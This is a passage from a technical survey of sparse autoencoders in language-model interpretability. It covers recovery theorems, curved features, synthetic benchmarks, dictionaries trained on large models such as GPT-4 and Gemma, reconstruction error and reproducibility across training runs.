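Richness is a strong assumption because some features never occur together, such as a text being entirely in French and a text being entirely in Japanese. The theorem also does not cover dictionaries that have more than M atoms and K or more of them active at once.

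**Recovery of common features first.** This theorem covers dictionaries with m < M atoms that only approximate the activations, provided their error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It assumes that exactly K features are active on every input and that their strengths vary over the whole range from 0 to 1. It also assumes that whenever one feature is active, any other given feature is absent with at least some fixed probability. (Two features that always occur together would be impossible to separate.) The dictionary then recovers feature i if

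pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where pᵢ is how often the feature is active and T(m) is the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common.

For example, if the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², then T(m) is proportional to 1/m, and the number of features the guarantee covers is proportional to √m. Making the dictionary 100 times larger increases that number only tenfold.

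The constant C does not depend on m or M, but for K = 2 and γ = 0.5 the proof gives a value above 10²³, so only a dictionary that already covers practically every feature could meet the condition. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is weak, and their simulated dictionaries recovered many more features than it guarantees. The theorem is still useful because it predicts that larger dictionaries will keep the common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones.

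**Hierarchies.** The recovery theorem excludes cases like "Paris" and "city", where one feature is never active without the other. The third theorem allows families of one parent and two children, in which exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. A large enough dictionary then has one latent that fires with the parent and one that fires with each child, for all sufficiently common families. In such families the directions themselves are no longer unique, because for any λ ≥ 0

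z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁).

If feature 1 (the parent) is active whenever feature 2 (the child) is, two dictionaries can represent the same activations with the same latents active on each input, but with different atoms for the child.

A negative λ gives the feature absorption described in the previous section. With λ = −1, the child's atom becomes a₂ + a₁ and the parent's strength becomes z₁ − z₂, which is zero if "city" and "Paris" are always equally strong. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the child is sometimes stronger than the parent, which would make the rewritten strength negative, and negative strengths aren't allowed. This result applies to real features only if they meet that assumption, which is an empirical question.

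Peng and colleagues also sketch an explanation of feature splitting. Suppose a model has features for pets, dogs and cats. If the dictionary has only one latent for these features, the best one is a blend that fires for every pet. With two, the best latents are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and there is no general pet latent. With three, each feature can have its own latent. The general pet latent should therefore disappear as the dictionary grows and later return, a prediction they tested on two embedding models.

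Curved features do not fit easily into this theory. If x is on a circle centred on the origin, so is −x, and each would need a description with at most K non-negative strengths. Adding the two descriptions gives a combination of at most 2K directions that sums to zero, which is not allowed under the theory. A loop away from the origin avoids this problem. For example, with seven perpendicular directions, one for each day of the week, activations would trace a closed loop if the strength passed gradually from each day to the next. Peng and colleagues similarly argue that correlated strengths alone can produce the curved shapes seen in real models. That is possible, but someone looking for the feature "day of the week" would still have to find all seven latents and notice that they belong together.

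### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues start from curved features instead. They use the name "additive mixture of manifolds" for their generalised hypothesis from the first section, in which an activation is a sum of points from a few active manifolds. Superposition arises in this model when the ambient dimensions of all the manifolds add up to more than the width of the activation. They claim only that the model is precise enough to prove things about, not that networks really work this way.

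The best outcome for an autoencoder would be subspace capture. A dictionary captures a manifold of ambient dimension k, with precision ε, if there is one fixed group G of at most k atoms such that

|x − the sum of zᵢ(x)aᵢ over i in G| ≤ ε for every point x on the manifold.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that this happens under three conditions: some k atoms span exactly the space that contains the manifold, the reconstruction error is small, and the coherence of the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1). The precision is then proportional to the reconstruction error. For a circle, k is 2, so all atoms must be more than 70.5 degrees apart (counting an atom and its opposite as the same line). For a sphere, k is 3, so the coherence must be below 1/5.

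This theorem assumes that the right k atoms are already in the dictionary, and shows only that an ideal encoder would use them. This encoder repeatedly adds the best-matching atom and refits all the strengths, which may be negative. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder the strengths can't be negative, so two atoms at right angles reach only a quarter of a circle centred on zero, and covering the whole circle with atoms in its plane takes at least three. But among any three atoms in a plane, two have a cosine of at least 0.5 in absolute value, which is above the limit of 1/3. So the theorem can't apply to an ordinary autoencoder that reconstructs such a circle from atoms in its plane. The theorem also covers only one manifold at a time. With ten circles active at once, the classical condition would have to hold for 20 atoms, and the limit would drop to 1/39.

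When more atoms are available than the ambient dimension requires, other arrangements become possible. In tiling, each latent covers one stretch of the manifold, and as the activation moves along it, one latent hands over to the next. The number of latents then depends on the size of the manifold and how finely they divide it, whereas in capture it depends only on the ambient dimension. In dilution, several partly redundant latents fire at every point, their membership changes gradually along the manifold, and no compact group can reconstruct the whole. (Bhalla and colleagues call the clean case "shattering" and use "tiling" for both.)

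All three arrangements can reconstruct the activations equally well, but they differ in which latents fire together. The latents always fire together under capture, rarely do under tiling, and fire in a mixture of patterns under dilution. Dilution is the hardest to interpret because neither single latents nor small groups make sense by themselves. The three arrangements are not sharply separated, though. For example, the four-atom dictionary from the previous section is a small group that spans the plane of a circle, but its latents are never all active together.

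### A circle by hand

On the circle of weekdays, the L1 penalty favoured seven atoms over four. A short calculation extends this to any number of atoms and shows why training would favour tiling. Place n atoms of length 1 at equal angles around a circle of radius 1, so that neighbours are 2π/n apart. A point midway between two neighbours is at an angle of π/n from each. The sum of the two atoms points straight at it and has length 2cos(π/n), so each atom needs a strength of 1/(2cos(π/n)). The two strengths add up to

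1/cos(π/n).

A point that coincides with an atom needs only one latent, with strength 1. The total strength averaged over the circle is (n/π)·tan(π/n).

| Atoms | Total strength midway | Average total strength | Squared error midway if only one latent may fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.65 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| 24 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.02 |

When two latents may fire, three atoms already reconstruct the circle perfectly, so extra atoms add no accuracy. But each refinement lowers the L1 penalty, which is proportional to the total strength. A limit on the number of active latents also favors finer tiling, as the last column shows. With fine tiling, one latent reconstructs the circle nearly as well as two, so the autoencoder can use the other for a different feature.

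Adding atoms brings quickly diminishing returns, because the average total strength can't fall below 1 and each doubling of the number of atoms removes about three quarters of the excess. The incentive to tile also comes from how the penalty is calculated. A penalty on the length of the pair of coordinates, √(z₁² + z₂²), would be the same everywhere on the circle and would give no reason to tile. This is part of the motivation for methods that treat a group of directions as one unit.

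### What each encoder assumes

What a sparse autoencoder can recover depends on its encoder as well as its loss, because the encoder limits which latents are possible. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes each encoder as a linear map followed by a projection, which moves the result to the nearest point in an allowed set. For ReLU, this set is all lists of non-negative numbers, and TopK further restricts it to lists with at most k non-zero entries. JumpReLU combines ReLU with an on-off step.

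The allowed set determines the region of activation space in which a latent fires. With ReLU and JumpReLU, the region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can be specific to a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. With TopK, a latent fires only when its pre-activation is among the k largest, so its region is wedge-shaped. TopK therefore suits concepts that differ in angle, and its fixed k suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that an autoencoder finds the concepts that match its design and can miss others.

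They demonstrated this with clusters of points as stand-ins for concepts. In two dimensions, some clusters lay close to the origin with others further out, so no straight line could separate them from the rest. On one such cluster, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had F1 scores of at most 0.5 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), compared with 1 for a cluster that a line could separate. In another test, with five clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded that cluster's dimension.

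A straight line can separate any one day from the others on an evenly spaced circle of weekdays. Hindupur and colleagues list this circle among the concepts that flat boundaries can't separate, which seems wrong for single days. Flat boundaries are well suited to tiling a circle of fixed radius, because each one cuts off a single arc, but they work badly when the radius varies. For example, a latent with a threshold of 0.9 fires within 26 degrees of its direction at radius 1, within 63 degrees at radius 2, and nowhere at radius 0.8.

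Their own design, SpaDE, measures the distance from the activation to a set of learned landmarks, and the strengths it assigns to them always add up to 1. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. But the concepts in that test were mutually exclusive, and Bhalla and colleagues show that landmarks fail when concepts occur together. If an activation is the sum of a weekday and a month, every landmark has to represent a combination of the two. Covering all the combinations takes 84 landmarks, compared with 19 atoms if each weekday and month has its own, and no landmark lies near the weekday circle.

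### How many latents a manifold can absorb

If finer tiling always lowers the loss, a common manifold might use up latents that could have gone to rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as a problem of dividing a budget. Feature i occurs with frequency pᵢ and causes a loss Lᵢ(nᵢ) when it has nᵢ latents. The autoencoder has N latents in total and minimises

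p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …, with n₁ + n₂ + … = N.

This assumes that each latent is used for only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that absorption and superposition violate these assumptions.

If every feature is either off or on at one fixed strength, one latent represents it perfectly and a second adds nothing, so the N latents go to the N most common features. For manifolds, the model's assumptions are that the loss on a feature falls gradually with its number of latents n, as n^(−β), and that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1+α)). At the optimum, one more latent must reduce the total loss equally whichever feature it goes to, so the number of latents for the i-th feature, nᵢ, is proportional to i^(−(1+α)/(1+β)).

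If β > α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, N. If β < α, the most common manifolds take up a fixed share of the latents as N grows, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, increasing the number of latents tenfold yields only five times as many features. A single manifold can cause this. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, with a small β, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

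So the pathology requires a manifold on which finer tiling keeps reducing the loss, but more slowly than feature frequencies decline. A circle doesn't meet this condition, since the removable part of its loss shrinks as 1/n² (β = 2). Higher-dimensional surfaces are more likely to cause the pathology, because it takes many more atoms to bring neighbours closer together. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents.

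But when they let the radius vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They consider this the more realistic case and the strongest argument against the pathology occurring. The result is probably due to the two designs they trained, ReLU and JumpReLU, whose latents have flat boundaries and so can't cover the same arc at every radius. TopK latents can, because their regions are wedge-shaped, so the pathology may still occur in TopK autoencoders.

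The value of α is even less certain. In Gemma Scope, Google's open collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, the frequency of latents falls with rank at slopes of −0.57 to −0.74. Michaud and colleagues take this to mean that α is 0.5 to 0.7, but in their formula the slope is −(1 + α), which would make α negative and rule out the pathology. A more speculative estimate, based on how language models improve with size, puts α at 0.07 to 0.34, above the β of their hollow spheres.

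They also looked for direct signs of runaway tiling. If thousands of latents shared one low-dimensional manifold, many would have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. Few latents did in the Gemma Scope autoencoders they examined. Some of these autoencoders had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine above 0.97, and in the one they checked, each of those neighbours was dead. Many of the live latents in these pairs fired on single digits or letters, and might be left over from a manifold that the autoencoder had begun to tile.

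## Synthetic data where the true features are known

The theorems in the previous section mostly concern the dictionaries that fit the activations best. Training might not find those, and on a real model nobody could tell whether it had. Researchers therefore also test autoencoders on invented features. They choose a set of directions and a frequency for each, add up the active directions to make artificial activations, and train an autoencoder on the activations alone. Then they compare its atoms with the original directions.

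The simplest score is the cosine similarity between each true feature and its nearest atom. This lets one atom count for several features, so some researchers first match atoms and features one to one. Even when the cosine is high, the latent may fire at the wrong times, so researchers also treat each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature and compute its F1 score. Too little training can also cause failures, which is why *Beyond SAEs* (2026) makes five passes over a million artificial activations.

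### Good reconstructions from the wrong atoms

Korznikov and colleagues ran a demanding version of this test, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. The features were independent, and in one setting they were all equally common. In the other, their frequencies ranged from about one activation in 16 to three in a million, to imitate the long tail of rare latents in real models.

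When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had an atom with a cosine above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. When feature frequencies were long-tailed, all four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%.

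In the long-tailed test, the autoencoders recovered almost exclusively the most common features, which makes the result less dramatic than it sounds. In this test, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. An autoencoder can therefore explain most of the variance while missing most of the features. This fits the theorem by Peng and colleagues in which a dictionary recovers common features first.

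When all features are equally frequent, rarity can't explain the failure, but interference may. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.1. If 20 features are active with strength 1, their overlaps add noise of about 0.45 (√20 × 0.1) to the dot product for every other feature. About 40 of the 3,180 absent features will then have a higher dot product than a typical active one. A one-step encoder would often choose the wrong latents even with the true dictionary, so the true atoms may have little advantage over blends.

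TopK's success shows that the activations contained enough information to find the directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit of 20 latents per activation leaves less room for alternative solutions, though they didn't test this. They also regard its lead as an artefact of the synthetic setting, because on a real model TopK autoencoders with frozen random parts scored about as well as fully trained ones. That conclusion seems too quick, because similar scores for the two kinds of autoencoder don't show that TopK recovers little.

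Training can also reach solutions that theorems about the lowest possible loss don't predict. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on nested features, where one feature occurs only together with another. With two such features, the best solution of the exact sparse-coding problem merges them. None of the 200 runs merged features, and none recovered the full dictionary. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median cosine between a feature and its best-matching atom was only 0.5 to 0.7, and about ten times as many latents as features were active. The runs covered 10 of 165 planned combinations of settings, so results may differ under other settings.

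A feature can sometimes be recovered even if the autoencoder gives it no latent of its own. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes a toy model in which some features share a low-dimensional subspace and don't get individual latents. When exactly one of these features is active, subtracting the correctly recovered features from the activation leaves a vector close to that feature's direction. Clustering many of these remainders can then recover the missing directions. In a real model, however, nobody would know which latents were correct and therefore safe to subtract.

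### Too few latents for correlated features

Korznikov and colleagues used independent features, but real features are often correlated. The difference matters when a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, which is almost certainly true for language models.

Suppose an autoencoder has a single latent for two perpendicular features, "city" and "Paris". Only "city" is active on 30% of activations, both are active on 10%, and each active feature has strength 1. An atom that points along "city" reconstructs other cities perfectly but has a squared error of 1 on Paris, so the average error is 0.100. If we turn the atom 17 degrees towards "Paris", the error on other cities rises to 0.08 and the error on Paris falls to 0.45. This reduces the average error to 0.070, the lowest possible with one atom.

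Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call such mixing feature hedging, and the frequencies in this example come from their paper, *Feature Hedging*. A higher L1 penalty doesn't prevent it here, because "Paris" never occurs without "city", so the blended latent fires no more often than a pure one. In other tests with one latent and two features, the atom took on a negative amount of the second feature when the two features tended to exclude each other. When they tended to occur together but neither required the other, a strong enough L1 penalty could keep the atom pure. With a latent for each feature, the autoencoder learned both correctly despite these correlations.

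Hedging comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse as the dictionary shrinks, whereas feature absorption gets worse as the dictionary grows. Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption but hedge more, because their first group of latents is in effect a very narrow autoencoder. Chanin and colleagues improved the balance by reweighting the groups' losses, but did not eliminate either problem.

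They also looked for hedging in the small model Gemma-2-2b. They added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder, continued training, and compared the old atoms with those of a copy trained for just as long without the additions. If an old atom contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, it should lose that part. The old atoms changed more along the directions of the new ones than along random directions. The effect was largest in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer but was still present at 65,536.

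### The wrong number of active latents

An autoencoder with a latent for every feature can still mix features if too few latents may be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained BatchTopK autoencoders on five perpendicular features, two of which were active on average. The first feature was correlated with each of the other four. With an average of two active latents (an L0 of 2), the autoencoder learned all five features correctly. At an L0 of 1.8, the atoms for the other four features each included part of the first, with the same sign as the correlation. This autoencoder started at the correct solution, and training moved it away.

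Negative correlations are common in language. Texts about French poetry rarely mention Harry Potter, so a latent for French poetry could contain a negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

A larger test had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. With an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while one built from the true features and held to the same L0 had 4.88. Researchers comparing the two by plotting reconstruction error against L0, as they often do, would have rejected the correct autoencoder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error.

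An L0 that is too high also causes mixing, but less than one that is too low. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, while at 5 every latent was affected. An autoencoder that started training at an L0 of 20 and gradually moved to 11 learned the right features, but one that started at 2 never fully recovered.

Nobody knows the true L0 of a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the average absolute cosine between pairs of atoms as an indirect measure. Atoms that contain parts of the same features point in more similar directions, and in the toy model this average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and the latents were best at detecting labelled concepts at roughly the same L0. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, and the researchers conclude that most are too sparse.

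That is plausible, but the measure is better at ruling out low values than at choosing the best one. For one layer of Gemma, it was nearly flat over a wide range. There may also be no single right value. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. Shi and colleagues cite later work by Chanin in which the atoms best matched the true features at one L0, while the latents' firing best matched the true firing at another.

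### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combines these complications in one large benchmark. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with frequencies that follow a power law and about 34 features active at a time. Trees contain 10,880 of the features, arranged the way "golden retriever" falls under "dog" and "dog" under "animal". A child can be active only if its parent is, children of the same parent exclude each other, and a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's. Weaker random correlations also link the features. The autoencoders have only 4,096 latents because autoencoders for language models also have fewer latents than there are features.

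No design came close to perfect recovery at any L0 from 15 to 45:

- **Matryoshka** autoencoders had the best atoms and the best detection, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, even though they reconstructed poorly.
- **BatchTopK and JumpReLU** were in between and nearly equal to each other.
- **Matching pursuit** had the best reconstruction but poor atoms and poor detection.

Supervised logistic probes, trained on the same activations to detect the 4,096 most common features, had an average F1 of 0.974. The information was therefore linearly available, but the autoencoders failed to separate it out. With more active latents allowed, the autoencoders detected more of a feature's occurrences but also produced more false alarms.

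Matching pursuit replaces the one-step encoder with a search that repeatedly picks the best-matching atom and subtracts its contribution, which in theory should handle overlapping features better. Overlaps also produce weak false readings for features that are absent, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call superposition noise. When they packed the features into fewer dimensions, explained variance fell as expected for every design except matching pursuit, where it rose even though the atoms and the detection got worse. With more overlap, the search finds more atoms that happen to fit the remainder, so training can lower the error without learning the true directions. A stronger encoder therefore won't necessarily help when the dictionary has to be learned at the same time.

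Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking. Recovery here is the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its nearest atom.

| Design | Explained variance, L0 = 20 | Recovery, L0 = 20 | Explained variance, L0 = 100 | Recovery, L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
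| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka comes last here, though it came first in the benchmark's own tests, which didn't include plain TopK. The two sets of results probably aren't comparable. With 4,096 atoms, the average over 16,384 nearly perpendicular features can't rise much above 0.5, because an atom that serves four features can have a cosine of at most about 0.5 with each. So a score of 0.825 implies a larger dictionary or a different way of averaging. Matryoshka's advantage may be specific to narrow dictionaries, or it may depend on training details, such as the special loss Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used to revive its dead latents. Until someone compares all the designs at the same width and with the same metrics, neither ranking is a good basis for choosing a design.

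### Curved features

In all these tests, every feature is a single direction. Bhalla and colleagues instead built a benchmark from 48 curved and flat shapes, with six variants of each of eight types: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (rolled-up sheets), helices, flat discs and line segments. The variants include circles of different radius and helices of different pitch. They centred every shape on zero, rescaled the shapes to the same average size so that none would dominate the loss, and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each activation is the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus a tiny amount of noise.

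They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents on these sums, with k between 3 and 25. To test for subspace capture, they picked, for each shape, the n atoms whose directions best explained its true contribution. They switched off all other latents and scored the fraction of that contribution that the remaining n reconstructed. If n equals the shape's ambient dimension and the score is close to 1, a compact group of latents has captured the shape.

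Capture was best near k = 4 active latents and got worse on both sides. At lower k, unrelated shapes shared the same atoms. At higher k, the autoencoder had more latents to reconstruct the shapes with, but many redundant latents fired at each point and individual latents became less specific (dilution). This made the shapes harder to find in the dictionary.

Small groups of atoms do better at k = 4 than at other values of k, but probably still not well enough to count as capture in the strict sense. The shapes have an average ambient dimension of about 2.6, so four of them need about ten coordinates, but k = 4 allows only four active latents. The test also puts autoencoders whose strengths can't be negative at a disadvantage. With that restriction, two atoms can explain at most three quarters of the variance of a circle centred on zero, so a perfect score with n = 2 is impossible. Bhalla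 and colleagues also tried up to two extra atoms, which removes this limit for circles.

In another respect, the benchmark is easy. The ambient dimensions of the 48 shapes add up to 126, just below the 128 available, so the shapes aren't in superposition by Bhalla and colleagues' own definition. The random subspaces overlap and cause interference, but the autoencoders fragmented the shapes even though there was room for all of them.

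The geometry of the true shapes was still present in the fragments, but it was visible only in whole groups of latents. The researchers found these groups by fitting a statistical model of which latents tend to fire together or exclude each other. The groups matched the true shapes most cleanly when k was about 8 to 16, well above the value that was best for capture. Decoding each group separately reproduced the shapes, including their holes and twists.

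### Who decides what a feature is

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower bound, because a design that fails when every feature really is a direction is unlikely to work on a real model. This holds only if the synthetic task is no harder than the real one. They estimate that features in their benchmark overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b. Korznikov and colleagues' test has 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, and a feature's largest overlap with another is typically more than twice as large as in SynthSAEBench, so an autoencoder could fail that test and still do better on a real model.

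Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also conclude that the autoencoders and their training are the bottleneck, not the linear representation hypothesis. Their results show that autoencoders have problems even when the hypothesis is true. But it is true by construction in every run, so the benchmark can't show how much of the trouble in real models comes from features that aren't directions. They acknowledge that nobody knows realistic values for the number of features, the correlations or the depth of the hierarchy, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include.

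Successful recovery on synthetic data is just as hard to generalize. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, discusses an experiment with 128 features in 42 dimensions, in which recovery depended on the target firing frequencies that the researchers set for groups of latents. All 128 features were equally common, each active in about 9% of samples. As the survey points out, the experiment is therefore not evidence about rare features in language.

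The scores also depend on what the author counted as one feature. Suppose a dictionary has seven latents, one for each day of the week. It gets a perfect score if the author generated the data from seven separate directions, but if the author generated the same seven points from a circle, it has split one feature into seven.

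## Dictionaries trained on large models

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so researchers can evaluate a dictionary by looking at examples that activate its atoms, measuring how much of the model's activations it fails to reconstruct, and training it again to see whether the same atoms come back.

### From one layer to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues trained their 2023 dictionaries on a one-layer transformer, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a model people use. Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and nearby latents responded to other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Others were more abstract.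 The programmer Simon Willison, in a note also titled *Scaling Monosemanticity*, picked out one for empathy of the "yeah, me too" kind, one for sycophantic praise and one for sarcastic praise.

The figure of 34 million is somewhat misleading, because only 12 million of these latents were alive. That count comes from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), which describes OpenAI's counterpart, a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. OpenAI trained it on 40 billion tokens, using activations from a layer five sixths of the way through the model. Only 7% of its latents were dead, whereas up to 90% died in test runs without the two precautions OpenAI took. Each latent's encoder vector started out equal to its atom, and an extra loss term trained dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones had missed. Both groups counted a latent as dead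 if it hadn't fired in 10 million tokens, so a latent for something extremely rare could count as dead too.

At this scale, descriptions of latents become harder to trust. Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" scores highly because it covers every case in which the latent is active, but it also covers many in which it is inactive. This problem gets worse as latents become more specific.

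For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to train a dictionary to convergence grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, so a dictionary ten times larger needed about 4.5 times as many tokens. Each latent therefore had fewer examples to learn from. Gao and colleagues say this trend must eventually break down. Larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error.

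### Open suites

Outsiders can't read the activations of Claude or GPT-4, so most later research uses autoencoders for open models. Google's first Gemma Scope collection had more than 400 autoencoders. Google DeepMind released its successor, *Gemma Scope 2*, in December 2025. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, and producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters.

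*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes separate JumpReLU autoencoders for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. An added penalty on latents that fire too often eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. This makes the dictionary tidier, but some real features, such as a text being in English, are probably more common than that.

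*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends dictionaries of about 262,000 latents with an L0 of 30 to 60 for most purposes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs of mixed features in a Gemma 2 model when L0 fell below about 200, well above the recommended range. If their measure is right and carries over to Gemma 3, the recommended dictionaries are too sparse.

In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen Team released *Qwen-Scope*, a suite of TopK autoencoders (k = 50 or 100) for every layer of seven Qwen models. One latent represents Chinese text, and it was highly active when a model switched to Chinese while answering an English prompt.

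| Model | Year | Largest dictionary | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | 2023 | 131,072 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2024 | 34 million | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 16 million | 1 |
| Gemma 3 (270M to 27B) | 2025 | 1 million | all, but the largest size at only four |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 (1.7B to 35B) | 2026 | 131,072 | all |

Individuals now train such suites as well. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* provides a Matryoshka dictionary of about 131,000 latents for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a newer Qwen model and was trained on 110 million tokens of code per layer. Since 2024, public dictionaries have spread to more models and layers, but none of these is as large as the ones for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

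### What the reconstruction leaves out

Even the largest dictionaries leave a good part of the activation unexplained, and the amount follows a regular pattern. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 autoencoders that gives the unexplained share of the variance for n latents with k active at a time:

e^(−0.50) · k^0.26 · n^(−0.017 − 0.042 ln k) + e^(−1.32) · k^(−0.085).

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't depend on n at all. Putting numbers in gives the following unexplained shares.

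| Latents | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.18 |

According to this fit, at least two thirds of the error at 16.8 million latents would remain no matter how many more were added. Gao and colleagues had not expected some error to remain regardless of dictionary size. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise.

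The second term can't strictly be a floor, though. As they also point out, an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with k = 1 by giving every possible activation its own atom, although such a dictionary would be useless. The term more likely represents errors that shrink too slowly to notice at the sizes tested. Noise would behave this way, and so would some curved features. On the hollow spheres that Michaud and colleagues simulated, a tenfold increase in latents reduced the loss by only about 11%.

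The size of the error is quite predictable, but its content is mostly unknown. McDougall and colleagues list the unexplained error among their open problems, asking how much autoencoders miss, how much that matters in practice, and whether anyone can find the "dark matter" of truly nonlinear features.

One way to measure the effect of reconstruction error is to replace the activation with its reconstruction and let the model continue. When the 16-million-latent dictionary's reconstructions replaced the activations at just one layer, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the resulting rise in loss with the rise from setting the activation to zero. Zeroing is so destructive that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. If zeroing raised the loss by 10 units,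 for example, a score of 98.2% would still leave a rise of 0.18. Small differences in loss can correspond to a lot of training compute, so the 10% figure is much more informative.

Explained variance alone doesn't show how much an autoencoder's errors harm the model's predictions. In GPT-2 Small, TopK autoencoders harmed predictions less than ReLU ones with the same reconstruction error. In Gemma 3, autoencoders for the residual stream left about the same share of variance unexplained as those for attention and MLP outputs, but harmed predictions more. This is probably because the residual stream carries everything the later layers receive, while the other two are only additions to it. McDougall and colleagues therefore fine-tuned some of their autoencoders with the second goal of keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones.

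### Two runs, two dictionaries

An autoencoder starts from random weights. If it finds the model's true features, a second run from different random weights should find them too.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two sparse autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on one MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They then matched latents one to one across the runs to maximize the average similarity between partners, once using encoder vectors and once using atoms. A latent counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of latents were shared. For dictionaries of 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

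The share of latents without a counterpart in another run fell only slowly as more runs were added. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Its match in another run responded to characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.10. A single run therefore misses features that a person would find meaningful.

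Agreement between autoencoders trained from different seeds rose with longer training but fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that every autoencoder in the first Gemma Scope had started from the same random seed. Similarities between atoms in neighbouring layers of that collection may therefore come partly from the shared seed. Gemma Scope 2 includes some autoencoders trained from additional seeds.

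*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports on 96 training runs of autoencoders with 16,384 latents on a middle layer of GPT-2. An atom counted as reappearing in another run if any atom there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. Atoms reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average, but few were near that average. Of all atoms, 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The proportions depended on the type of autoencoder.

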